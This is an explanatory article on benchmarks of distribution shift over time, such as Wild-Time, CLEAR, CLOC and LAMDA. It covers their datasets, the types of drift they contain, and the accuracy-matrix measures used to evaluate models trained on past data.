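# Benchmarks of distribution shift over years of collected data

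## What is a benchmark of distribution shift over time?

A benchmark of distribution shift over time is a collection of dated, labelled examples with a rule for splitting them by date. Researchers train a model on the earlier examples and measure how well it does on the later ones. The two parts differ because of changes in the world, and in how people recorded it, during the years in between, not because anyone edited the later data to make it harder. This matters in practice because a model in use nearly always works on data newer than its training data.

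A simple example uses school portraits. For *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 37,921 front-facing photographs from American high-school yearbooks of 1905 to 2013. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) used most of them for a benchmark in *Wild-Time*. They shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 grey pixels, trained a classifier on the years 1930 to 1970 to label each student male or female, and tested it on the years 1971 to 2013. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on unseen portraits from the training years and about 80% of the time on the later ones. The students' appearance had changed while the meaning of the labels stayed the same. Among the girls, Ginosar and colleagues found finger waves in the 1930s, bobs and "winged" flips in the 1960s, and long hair and Afros in the 1970s. Smiles also grew broader over the century in both sexes.

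### Two mixtures of periods

Yao and colleagues cut the calendar into periods and give each example a timestamp, meaning the period to which it belongs (a single year for the portraits). Every period $t$ has its own distribution $P_t$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The training data and the test data are then two weighted mixtures of the same $T$ distributions:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t^{\text{train}} P_t, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t^{\text{test}} P_t.$$

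The weights are shares, so each set adds up to one. A cut-off date determines which weights are zero. In the yearbook test, the training weights are zero after 1970 and the test weights are zero through 1970. Temporal distribution shift is a change over time in $P_t$, the joint distribution of inputs and labels. If all the $P_t$ were identical, the training and test mixtures would be identical for any weights, and the date of the split would make no difference.

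Ordinary training takes no notice of dates. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method, looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples,

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the prediction $f_\theta(x_i)$ is from the true label. Timestamps do not enter the formula, though they have an indirect effect through the number of examples in each period. Of the 14,901 portraits in the yearbook training set, 2,812 come from 1965 to 1969 and 1,051 from 1930 to 1934, so the late 1960s weigh almost three times as much in the average as the early 1930s.

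In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the training years, such as the 98% above, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the years after them, such as the 80%. The difference between them is only a first estimate of how much the shift lowers accuracy, because the later years may simply be harder to classify. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of many kinds of shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) raise this problem for shifts in general and prefer to compare models on the same test examples when the data allow it.

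### What can change

A joint distribution $P(x,y)$ is the product of $P(x)$, how common each input is, and $P(y \mid x)$, how likely each label is given the input. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), which compares neural architectures on timestamped data, uses this factorization to separate three kinds of change.

Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For instance, broad smiles become more common in yearbooks, but this doesn't affect the sex of the student in any particular picture. Label shift is a change in the frequencies of the labels, $P(y)$. The mix of subject categories on the preprint server arXiv differs from year to year, so a classifier of paper titles that learned how common each category was in 2010 starts from the wrong base rates later. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so that the correct label for the same input changes.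 Yao and colleagues give the example of the phrase "neural network attack", which was first popular in the security community and later became more common in machine learning. A title containing that phrase would now suggest a different category than it once did.

These kinds overlap. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, point out that $P(y)$ cannot change unless $P(x)$ or $P(y \mid x)$ also changes. In one of their examples, a stream contains two products in equal numbers, and one in ten of each is defective. The maker then improves the first product so that only one in twenty is defective. The mix of products, $P(x)$, stays the same. $P(y \mid x)$ has changed for the first product, which is concept drift, but the overall share of defects has also fallen from 10% to 7.5%, which is label shift.

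With real data, whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept drift can depend on how one defines the input. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), which proposes metrics for temporal shift, describes the yearbook portraits as smooth drift mostly in $P(x)$, whereas Holzinger and Colletti see both covariate shift and concept drift in them. Suppose the classifier labels a long-haired boy from 1975 as female. If $x$ is the whole photograph, he is a rare kind of input that has become more common, and his correct label was always clear, so this is covariate shift. If $x$ is hair length alone, long hair has become weaker evidence for "female", which is concept drift. For a network that relies heavily on hair, the shift therefore acts as concept drift even when it is only covariate shift in the full photographs.

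A model can lose a lot of accuracy even when only $P(x)$ changes. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, notes that such a change does not affect the decision boundary, the line in input space that separates one label from another, and that some researchers therefore call it "virtual" drift. That is true of the best possible boundary, but a trained model only approximates it. When the inputs move to regions where training examples were scarce, the approximation can be badly off.

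Webb et al. and Lu et al. use "concept drift" for any change in $P(x,y)$, though Webb et al. complain that the field applies its terms inconsistently. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025), which presents a method for predicting well in unseen later periods, uses "diversity shift" for changes in $P(x)$ and "correlation shift" for changes in $P(y \mid x)$. The narrow sense of concept drift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, is more useful for benchmarks because the broad sense already has a name, temporal distribution shift.

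### Timestamps and domains

Koh and colleagues wrote the mixture formula for domains, and Yao and colleagues replaced the domains with time periods. A domain is a labelled source of data that researchers treat as a single distribution. In *WILDS*, the domains include five hospitals, whose laboratories stain tissue slides differently, and 323 wildlife cameras, each with its own angle, background and light. They also include product reviewers and code repositories. Older tests used image styles as domains, with cartoons for training and photographs for testing. "Spatial" shift is a convenient name for all such changes between sources, including changes of user or style that have nothing to do with geography.

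Unlike hospitals, time periods have an order, so shuffling them loses information. Temporal domain generalization, the field that tries to learn from past periods how to predict in a future one, includes this order in its definition. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* defines the training periods as having timestamps $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$ and the aim as low error at some $t_f > t_S$. How much order there is depends on how precise the dates are, as *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) notes. The hospital records in *Wild-Time* are dated only by three-year block to protect patients' privacy, so the order of two admissions in the same block is unknown.

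Slides from different hospitals fall into separate domains, but hairstyles change gradually from one year to the next. Ginosar and colleagues trained a network to guess the year of a girl's portrait out of 83 possible years. It named the exact year 11% of the time, against 1.2% for chance, with a median error of four years, and most of its confusions were between neighbouring years. This suggests that trends continue across calendar years, so researchers must choose where one period ends and the next begins. *Wild-Time* uses one period per year for the portraits, while *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) merges every two years and gets 42 domains from the same dataset. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) sorts photographs from Flickr by upload date and divides them into 11 buckets with equal numbers of images, so a bucket covers less time when people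 upload more.

Because the boundaries are arbitrary, two neighbouring periods may have the same distribution, and Yao and colleagues allow $P_t$ to equal $P_{t-1}$. This is awkward for methods that compare domains to find what they have in common, since they may receive two labels for one distribution. For the same reason, change over time can be slow in ways that a move between hospitals cannot. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes abrupt change from two slower forms. In "gradual" drift, an old and a new distribution coexist while the new one takes over. In "incremental" drift, a single distribution keeps evolving. *Wild-Time* uses "gradual" in its ordinary sense, which covers both slower forms.

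The test period is also always later than every training period, so the model has to extrapolate in terms of dates. By contrast, a new hospital may well stain its slides in a way that falls between the methods of two hospitals in the training set, and a model trained on both has a fair chance of doing well.

Distributions that are further apart in time need not differ more, because earlier patterns can return. Researchers who study data streams call this recurring drift. Webb and colleagues distinguish drift magnitude, the distance between the distributions at the start and end of an interval, from path length, the sum of all the small steps in between. A fashion that goes out and returns has a long path and a small magnitude. The yearbook photos show hints of this. Smiles shrank between the 1950s and the 1960s, against the long-term trend, and Yao and colleagues found their models more accurate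 on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986.

Knowing the order of the years could help a learner. If change is slow, the most recent training year is probably the best guide to the next, so a learner could give it more weight or keep updating on new data. If change also has a steady direction, a learner could estimate that direction from past periods and continue it. Neither is possible with an unordered set of hospitals. Language-model training text provides some evidence of such a direction. On corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that performance worsens smoothly as training and test dates move apart, and that it worsens more when a model is trained on the past and tested on the future than when the order is reversed. A plausible reason is that later text still mentions earlier events, but earlier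 text cannot mention later ones. This asymmetry makes the order worth trying to use, but it does not establish that the next step is predictable, and web text is very different from portraits or hospital records.

### How the benchmarks came about

Research on changing data is much older than these benchmarks. In *Beyond Incremental Processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) considered how a learner can distinguish noise from the start of concept drift when it fails to predict an outcome. Their program STAGGER learned logical rules and revised them as the concept changed. Lu and colleagues trace the idea of concept drift to Schlimmer and Granger's journal paper *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986).

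The field that grew from this work studies data streams, in which examples arrive one after another. Much of it concerns detecting when the data has changed. The Drift Detection Method, one of the most cited algorithms, tracks a classifier's error rate, starts to train a replacement when the rate passes a warning level, and switches to the replacement when the rate passes a second level. Lu and colleagues observe that most such methods assume the true label arrives after each prediction. A test with a single cut-off date does not provide this feedback. Researchers generated many of the datasets from rules, often with a sudden change, and real datasets such as Electricity (45,312 records) and Airlines (539,384) had only eight and seven attributes respectively. In the real streams, nobody knew exactly when a drift began or ended, and some streams mixed several types of drift, so Lu and colleagues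 warn that using them to compare methods may give biased results.

Continual learning addresses the related problem of training one model on a sequence of tasks without it losing what it learned from earlier ones. Its standard tests create the sequence artificially. Permuted-MNIST scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way for each task, and Split-CIFAR divides a fixed set of small photographs into groups of classes and presents the groups in turn. Lin and colleagues object that these changes are so abrupt that knowledge from past tasks cannot carry over to future ones. They add that a crude method that trains from scratch on each new task still does quite well under these conditions, which means that good results on these benchmarks show little about a method's ability to learn from past data.

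*WILDS* collected ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, including shifts over time. Only its satellite images have an official split by date, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onward. A model's score on them is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst, so the score mixes the effects of time and place. Koh and colleagues also tried splitting Amazon and Yelp reviews by year. They compared a model trained on older reviews with one trained on reviews from the test years, and the largest gap in any year was 1.1 percentage points for Amazon and 3.1 for Yelp. They left out both splits because *WILDS* only included datasets with a substantial drop in performance.

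*CLEAR* and *Wild-Time* made time the main subject. Lin and colleagues present *CLEAR* as the first continual image-classification benchmark with natural change. It uses photographs from 2004 to 2014 and tests each model on the period right after its training data. *Wild-Time* covers images, health records and text in five datasets. Yao and colleagues chose datasets that had dates, naturally occurring change, a gradual decline from one period to the next and, as in *WILDS*, a substantial drop in accuracy. Requiring a substantial drop makes sense for comparing remedies, but it makes the average drop on the benchmark a poor guide to how often models trained on old data fail in general. On the Amazon reviews, for example, accuracy hardly fell over several years. Yao and colleagues then compared 13 methods, nine of which came from continual learning or from work on shifts between domains.

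## Which datasets are used, and what changes in them over the years?

*Wild-Time* has five datasets but six tasks, because its hospital records are used for two of them. Yao and colleagues chose the datasets by three criteria: naturally occurring change in dated data, a substantial drop in accuracy, and a gradual decline. They argue for the last criterion on the grounds that existing benchmarks of shifts between domains and groups already cover sudden change, and that a model can extrapolate a trend more easily when the change is slow.

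Yao and colleagues trained two models by ERM and tested both on the same later examples to check whether those examples are simply harder. The first model trained only on the earlier years, which they call the standard split, and the second trained on data from all years, the mixed split. If the second model does much better, the first does poorly because its training data is old, not because the test is hard.

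### The rejected candidates

Yao and colleagues presented the first version of *Wild-Time* at a workshop in 2022. They tested nine methods on its seven datasets and found an average performance drop of 21% from the training years to the later ones. The full paper, from the same year, has five datasets, 13 methods and an average drop of 20%, although one sentence still refers to seven datasets. The two removed datasets were almost certainly Drug-BA and Precipitation. The appendix describes both in as much detail as the other five and explains why they are not part of the benchmark.

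Drug-BA is a drug-discovery dataset in which the model predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to its target protein. The measurements come from patents, journals and laboratory assays from 2013 to 2020, and the standard split tests models on data from after 2016. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72 with the mixed split and 0.36 with the standard split. This drop was large enough to include the dataset, but Yao and colleagues rejected it because the change was not gradual. Nearly all of the drop came in 2017, the first test year.

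The Precipitation dataset consists of millions of weather records from a single year, 2018 to 2019. Each has 123 meteorological measurements, from which the model has to predict one of nine classes of precipitation. Yao and colleagues left the dataset out because they saw no clear gap between accuracy on the standard split (46.1%) and the mixed one (47.6%). It would have been poorly suited to studying change over years anyway, since most of the change within a year of weather is seasonal and recurs every year.

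Yao and colleagues did not apply the criteria very strictly to the datasets they kept. On the hospital readmission task, ERM scored 61.3% with the standard split and 57.2% with the mixed one, so training data from the test years made the model worse. By the standard that excluded Precipitation, this task should have been excluded too. In the yearbook portraits, accuracy goes up and down over the test years instead of declining steadily. Among their limitations, they also mention some sudden shifts in the benchmark that they could not explain.

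The instructions for Yao and colleagues' *Wild-Time* package still list Drug-BA as an option alongside the five official datasets, so a paper that reports results "on Wild-Time" may include it.

### The five datasets in Wild-Time

The table lists the six tasks. Its sizes and cut-offs come from the counts per period in the appendix; the text of the paper gives different figures in several places. A cut-off of "1930–1970 / 1971–2013" means training on the first range and testing on the second.

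| Task | Input and label | Examples | Years and periods | Fixed split | Model | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Portrait; male or female | 37,189 | 1930–2013, single years | 1930–1970 / 1971–2013 | Four-layer convolutional network | Fashion, social norms, population |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite image; one of 62 land uses | 141,696 | 2002–2017, single years | 2002–2012 / 2013–2017 | DenseNet-121 | Buildings, land, environment |
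| MIMIC-Readmission | Diagnosis and treatment codes; back in hospital within 15 days or not | 270,617 | 2008–2019, three-year blocks | 2008–2013 / 2014–2019 | Transformer | Treatments, patients |
| MIMIC-Mortality | Same codes; died in hospital or not | 270,617 | 2008–2019, three-year blocks | 2008–2013 / 2014–2019 | Transformer | Treatments, patients |
| HuffPost | News headline; one of 11 sections | 63,907 | 2012–2018, single years | 2012–2015 / 2016–2018 | DistilBERT | Events, style |
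| arXiv | Paper title; one of 172 categories | 2,057,952 | 2007–2022, single years | 2007–2016 / 2017–2022 | DistilBERT | Research topics and vocabulary |

Some reported sizes are smaller. The main text of the paper gives 33,431 portraits and 216,487 hospital records, which counts only the training data left after Yao and colleagues set aside 10% of the portraits and 20% of the records in each period for ID testing. The paper's overview gives 118,886 satellite images, which is the full number minus the 22,810 held-out images from the training years. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023), which uses the portraits in its experiments, repeats the figure of 33,431.

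Yao and colleagues chose the cut-off for each dataset by trying every split from 40% training and 60% test to 80% training and 20% test, running ERM on each, and keeping the one with the largest gap between ID and OOD accuracy. The drops they report are therefore the largest that ERM showed in this range rather than typical ones. The hospital records allowed only two splits within these limits because they are divided into four blocks.

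**Yearbook.** The portraits come from 128 high schools in 27 American states. Yao and colleagues left out the years 1905 to 1929, which have few pictures, and shrank the images from 96 by 96 pixels to make the download smaller. The classifier is a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters over the image, and it is trained from scratch. Hair, clothes, smiles and the mix of students all change over the decades. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a binary gender label excludes nonbinary students and may misgender transgender ones.

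The 1970 portraits may have been placed on both sides of the cut-off by mistake. The training and ID test sets together contain 16,578 portraits, 828 more than the appendix lists for 1930 to 1969, which fits the stated plan to make 1970 the last training year. But the later test set contains 21,439 portraits, exactly the number the appendix lists for 1970 to 2013. If the software matches these counts, about 745 of the later test images (3.5%) were also used in training.

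**FMoW-Time** rearranges the satellite images in *WILDS*, which come from a collection called Functional Map of the World. The images show places in more than 200 countries, and the model has to classify what the land or building is used for. *WILDS* uses different locations for training, validation and testing, and Yao and colleagues built their years from these parts. The places in the later years are therefore also new to the model, so it can't do well by recognising sites from training. *Wild-Time* reports accuracy over all regions for each year instead of accuracy in the worst region. This shows more about the effect of time but hides poor performance in particular places. Yao and colleagues note that models in *WILDS* did poorly on images from Africa.

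The paper gives different cut-offs for the FMoW-Time images. In the main text, training runs up to 2015 and testing covers 2016 and 2017. One paragraph of the appendix gives 12 training years and four test years, and another gives the ranges 2002–2013 and 2013–2018. The image counts show which years were used, because the 99,673 training images are exactly those from 2002 to 2012 and the 42,023 test images are those from 2013 to 2017. The Wild-Time project's website, *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*, lists an accuracy of 52.0% for ERM on this dataset, against 54.1% in the paper, without explaining the difference. Comparing FMoW-Time results across papers requires checking which years each one tested on.

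The images are also spread very unevenly across the years. Of the 76,863 training images, 57,139, or about three quarters, are from 2010 to 2012, the last three years before the cut. For a model that ignores dates, this is almost the same as training on recent data only. The model is DenseNet-121, a standard image network, and it starts from weights that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

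**MIMIC-IV** contains records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each admission is one example. The input is a list of codes from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), one for each diagnosis and treatment, with a marker showing which it is. The input doesn't include test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes the codes like words in a sentence. Yao and colleagues expect its predictions to become less accurate over time because new treatments appear and the patients change.

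The benchmark probably covers admissions to the whole hospital, although Yao and colleagues describe the tasks as predictions for patients in intensive care. Under the package instructions, users download the tables of patients, admissions, diagnoses and procedures from the database's general modules, and none of these tables is specific to intensive care. There are also 270,617 admissions, a large number for the 53,150 patient records that Yao and colleagues report. If the benchmark does cover the whole hospital, the tasks are broader, and for many patients easier, than their description implies.

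MIMIC-IV is the only one of the five datasets with restricted access. PhysioNet, which distributes the records, requires users to confirm their identity, complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Users can then run a script from *Wild-Time* to produce the benchmark from the original files.

The **HuffPost** dataset comes from a public collection of about 200,000 headlines from the American news site, sorted into 41 sections. Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 sections that appear in every year from 2012 to 2018, among them Crime, Comedy, Tech and Travel. This makes the task well defined, but it excludes the opening and closing of sections, one of the most obvious ways a newspaper changes. The remaining changes are in the news itself and in how editors write about it. One of the paper's training examples, from the Tech section, is about a broken app that lost the Romney campaign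 votes in 2012, while its example from the test years is about a Tesla crash and the car's Autopilot. Yao and colleagues classify the headlines with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with a classification layer on top.

**arXiv.** This is the largest dataset, with about 80% of all the examples in *Wild-Time*. The model, again DistilBERT, predicts a paper's main subject category from its title alone. *Wild-Time* illustrates concept drift with the real titles of two papers about fooling neural networks. "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings", a training example, is labeled cryptography and security, while a later title about a "blackbox attack" is labeled machine learning.

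Yao and colleagues sorted the papers in this dataset by when they were last updated, not when they were published, so a paper from 2001 that was revised in 2009 counts as one from 2009. This probably explains why the number of titles jumps from 69,400 in 2008 to 229,161 in 2009 and then falls to 56,295 in 2010, since research output could hardly change that much so quickly. It also means that some of the titles in the test years are old, which should make the shift look milder than it is.

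The arXiv model makes 6,000 training updates with 64 titles each, or 384,000 titles in total. Its training set has more than a million titles, so it trains on fewer than four in ten of them. The HuffPost model makes the same number of updates with 32 headlines each, but its training set is so much smaller that the model goes through it about five times.

Yao and colleagues found that both the inputs and the label frequencies change in all five datasets. They regard the change in label frequencies as part of the natural shift and did not correct for it. A drop in accuracy on *Wild-Time* may therefore come from covariate shift, label shift or concept drift, and the benchmark doesn't separate them.

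### CLEAR

*CLEAR* partly separates changes in the images from changes in how common each class is, because Lin and colleagues controlled the number of images in every class. They had to create the labels from scratch, since people who upload holiday pictures rarely label them consistently, whereas yearbook publishers, hospitals and newspapers label their own data in the course of their work.

The Flickr photographs come from YFCC100M, a public collection of about 100 million photographs and videos. Lin and colleagues took 7.8 million of the photographs, or about 700,000 for each of the 11 buckets. Checking all of these by hand would have been far too expensive, so they first narrowed them down with CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP represents images and text as points in the same space, so a picture of a camera is close to the word "camera". Lin and colleagues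 wrote a text query for each class, ranked the images in each bucket by their closeness to the query and kept the top 0.1%, or about 700 images (600 according to their supplement). Three crowd workers then looked at each candidate to remove CLIP's mistakes. The final dataset has 300 images for each class in each bucket.

Ten of the classes are things whose appearance changed over the decade. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022), which uses *CLEAR* to test a training method, gives laptops and cameras as examples. The eleventh class is "background", for images that show none of the ten. The earliest bucket has no labels. The other 10 buckets each have 300 labelled images per class, which makes 33,000 in total, less than half a percent of the collection. A network can still learn general visual features from the unlabelled photographs.

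*CLEAR* has 300 images per class in every bucket, so there is no label shift. If a model trained on early buckets does worse on later ones, it must be because laptops, cameras and the other classes look different or because people photograph them differently. This makes *CLEAR* easier to interpret than *Wild-Time* but also less realistic, because some classes surely became more or less common on Flickr over ten years.

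Selecting images with CLIP may also keep unusual ones, such as a picture of a strange-looking camera, from reaching the crowd workers, because CLIP gives high ranks to images that it scores as typical of a class. An old classifier would probably fail on such unusual images, so leaving them out may make the change over time look smaller. Upload dates are also only a rough guide to when someone took a picture. A family album from the 1980s that was scanned and uploaded in 2010 is dated 2010, much as an old paper with a recent revision gets a recent date in the arXiv dataset.

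Lin and colleagues later made a larger version with 100 classes, *CLEAR-100*, and the original is now known as *CLEAR-10*. Their documentation's examples of change in *CLEAR-100* include bulky desktop computers, old-fashioned analog watches and games with two-dimensional pixel art, as they looked in 2004. The two versions formed the two parts of AIcrowd's public competition, the *CVPR 2022 CLEAR Challenge* (2022). The project page now offers training images and separate test sets for both versions.

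### CLOC

Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021) used the same Flickr collection to build a much larger benchmark, CLOC (continual localization). It has about 39 million photographs, over a thousand times as many as the labelled part of *CLEAR*. It could be this large because the task needs no human labelling. The model must predict which of 712 regions of the world a photograph was taken in, and the photograph's location data provides the answer. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay* gives the period covered as 2004 to 2014, while *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* gives 2007 to 2014.

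The task is hard even without the shift, because many photographs contain no clue to where they were taken. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary training that ignores the order of the images reaches between 10% and 20% accuracy on held-out data. This is still far better than guessing among 712 regions.

CLOC's images arrive in chronological order, and the model predicts the location of each new batch before it learns the answers, so there is no single cut-off date. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) reports that Cai and colleagues reserved the first two million images, about 5%, for training a starting model and set aside 1% of the data throughout for validation. In each batch, they scored only the images from the first new album.

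This last rule exists because people upload their photographs in albums. If the last ten pictures were from Rome, the next one probably is too, and a model can get it right by repeating its latest answer. That kind of change happens within hours or days and has little to do with how the world's photographs change over years. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* notes that several later papers dropped the rule and count every image. This alone may make their scores much higher, so they should not be compared with scores under the original rule. They are also less relevant to long-term change, because a model may score well mainly by recognizing which album it is in.

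Flickr images also disappear over time. In the same paper, about 5% of the images failed to download or decode, leaving 37,093,769. Anyone who repeats an old experiment on CLOC may therefore use a slightly different dataset, and the missing images may not be a random sample.

The Continual Google Landmarks dataset has 430,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* uses it with CLOC and with the portraits and satellite images from *Wild-Time*.

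### LAMDA

Most of these datasets are quite old. The portraits end in 2013, the Flickr photographs in 2014, the satellite images in 2017 and the arXiv titles in 2022. A newer benchmark, *LAMDA* (2025), covers malicious Android software from 2013 to 2025. It contains 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo, an archive of Android software. The year 2015 is missing because the archive's identifiers for that year were not available. The malicious apps belong to 1,380 known families, which are groups of programs with a common origin, and over 150,000 further samples have no family label.

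A model receives a list of static features that software can extract from the app file, such as the permissions the app asks for. It does not run the app or read its full code. The choice of features follows Drebin, an earlier malware detector. Some of the drift in these features has harmless causes, for example when Google changes Android's programming interfaces or developers change their habits. But *LAMDA* names the adaptive strategies of malware authors as the most important cause.

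Unlike the people behind the other datasets' portraits and headlines, malware authors have a strong incentive to change whatever features current detectors rely on. A method that works on portraits or headlines could therefore fail on malware. Past trends in the features may also be a worse guide to the next year, since malware authors can abandon a trick as soon as detectors learn it.

The family labels let researchers see whether a detector fails because new families have appeared or because a known family has changed, which a single accuracy for each year does not show. *LAMDA* also uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Comparing these contributions across years shows which permissions or other features stop being useful signs of malware and which ones replace them.

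## How is performance over time measured?

Nearly all the measures in this field summarise an accuracy matrix, a table in which each row is a model with its own training cut-off and each column is a test period. Here is an invented one for four periods, with accuracy in percent:

| Model trained through | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 64 |
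| Period 2 | 88 | 90 | 66 | 74 |
| Period 3 | 84 | 87 | 72 | 86 |
| Period 4 | 80 | 84 | 75 | 92 |

Let $A_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on test period $j$ of model $i$, which is trained on data through period $i$. For example, $A_{2,3}$ is 66%. The diagonal cells show accuracy on held-out examples from the last period in a model's training data. Cells above the diagonal show accuracy on later periods, and cells below it show accuracy on earlier ones. Period 3 is hard in this example, since even model 3 reaches only 72% accuracy on it.

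"Trained through period 3" can mean several things. Holzinger and Colletti train each model on all the data up to its cut-off, which they call cumulative training. The ERM models in *Tracking Adaptation Time* train on a single year each. Continual-learning methods take the previous model and update it with the newest period. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which predicts loan outcomes, includes a rolling rule that trains the model for 2015 loans only on loans from 2012 to 2014. Two papers can therefore apply the same formula to the same dataset and get different results because they trained the model for each row differently.

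### A single cut-off

*Wild-Time*'s main test, the fixed split, uses only one row of the matrix. If $s$ is the cut-off and $\mathcal{T}_{\text{test}}$ is the set of periods after it, Yao and colleagues report

$$\text{Avg} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{test}}} A_{s,t}, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{test}}} A_{s,t}.$$

With a cut-off after period 2, the average is (66 + 74) / 2 = 70% and the worst period is 66%. In-distribution accuracy is the mean over the training periods, (88 + 90) / 2 = 89%, so the drop to the 70% average is 19 points.

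The result depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut after period 1, OOD accuracy is 68.7% and ID accuracy is 90%, a drop of 21.3 points. With a cut after period 3, OOD accuracy is 86% and ID accuracy is (84 + 87 + 72) / 3 = 81%, a gain of 5 points. Yao and colleagues' rule, which chooses the split with the largest gap, would allow a cut after period 2 or period 3 and would choose period 2. The reported result would be a drop of 19 points, even though a cut one period later shows a gain.

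The average gives every period the same weight, however many examples it has. In the satellite data, the 6,149 images from 2017 count as much as the 15,959 from 2016. Worst-period accuracy tends to fall as the number of test periods rises. The yearbook task has 43 test years with about 500 portraits each. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in every year, chance alone would put the worst year roughly four points below the average. This effect is much smaller in the hospital tasks, which have only two test periods, so comparing worst-period scores across datasets makes little sense.

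The scores don't all have the same unit either. To score predictions of death in hospital, Yao and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy, because deaths are rare and a model that predicted survival for everyone would be highly accurate. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so a ten-point drop doesn't mean ten more mistakes per hundred patients. Random guessing scores 50%, whatever the share of deaths.

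Yao and colleagues' mixed split, which checks whether the later examples are simply harder, also fits into the matrix. Model 4, which is trained on data from all four periods, scores (75 + 92) / 2 = 83.5% on periods 3 and 4, compared with 70% for model 2. By this estimate, 13.5 of the 19 points come from the missing newer data and the other 5.5 from harder examples. But model 4 also has more training data, which could explain part of its lead.

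The mixed split could also inflate the model's score, because the OOD test set contains every example from the later years. Unless Yao and colleagues' software removes the overlap, the model has already been trained on many of the test examples with their labels. The inflated score would make old training data look more harmful than it is.

### Repeated cut-offs

Streaming evaluation uses many rows. Yao and colleagues train up to each period in turn and test on the next $K$ periods:

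$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{TK} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j=t+1}^{t+K} A_{t,j}, \qquad \text{Worst}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{t < j \le t+K} A_{t,j}.$$

$K$ is 10 years for the portraits, six for the satellite images and arXiv titles, and three for the headlines. For the hospital records, $K$ is one three-year block, so the average and worst scores are the same.

The formula doesn't work near the end of the data, where models have fewer than $K$ later periods to be tested on. Take $K = 2$ in the example. Model 1 has two later cells, 82 and 60, and model 2 has 66 and 74. Model 3 has only one, 86, and model 4 has none. Dividing the sum of these five cells by $TK = 8$, as the formula requires, gives 46%, which is lower than any number in the matrix. Leaving out the incomplete rows gives an average of 70.5% and a worst score of 63%. Keeping model 3 with its single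 cell raises these to 75.7% and 70.7%. Yao and colleagues plot the results separately for each training period, so the incomplete rows don't distort their graphs, but anyone who reports a single streaming score has to choose how to handle them. The choice matters most for short datasets. Three of the seven years of headlines, for example, have fewer than three later years to test on.

The fixed split covers the same periods as one row of the streaming evaluation with $K$ long enough to reach the end of the data. Yao and colleagues describe it as such a row, but the training differs. In the fixed split, a yearbook model receives 3,000 updates on portraits from all the training years together. In the streaming evaluation it receives 100 updates per year, so the two can produce different models for the same cut-off.

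### Random splits and next-period tests

In continual learning, the usual procedure is to split each period's examples at random, train on one part and test on the other. Lin and colleagues call this the IID protocol, for "independent and identically distributed", because the training and test examples of a period come from the same distribution. With held-out examples from every period, researchers can fill in the whole matrix. For $N$ periods, *CLEAR* has four main measures:

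$$\text{In-domain} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{i,i}, \qquad \text{Next-domain} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} A_{i,i+1},$$

$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} A_{i,j}, \qquad \text{Backward transfer} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i>j} A_{i,j}.$$

In-domain accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, (90 + 90 + 72 + 92) / 4 = 86%. Next-domain accuracy is the mean of the cells one period ahead, (82 + 66 + 86) / 3 = 78%. Forward transfer is the mean of all six cells above the diagonal, 72%, and backward transfer is the mean of the six below it, 83%.

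"Transfer" is a confusing name for these averages, because earlier work on continual learning used it for a difference. Lin and colleagues mention a version of backward transfer that takes each cell below the diagonal and subtracts the diagonal cell for the same test period. Model 4 scores 80% on period 1, where model 1 scored 90%, so the difference is −10 points. The six differences average −4 points. This version shows directly that the models forget, whereas the 83% average is hard to interpret without knowing how well the models did on those periods to begin with.

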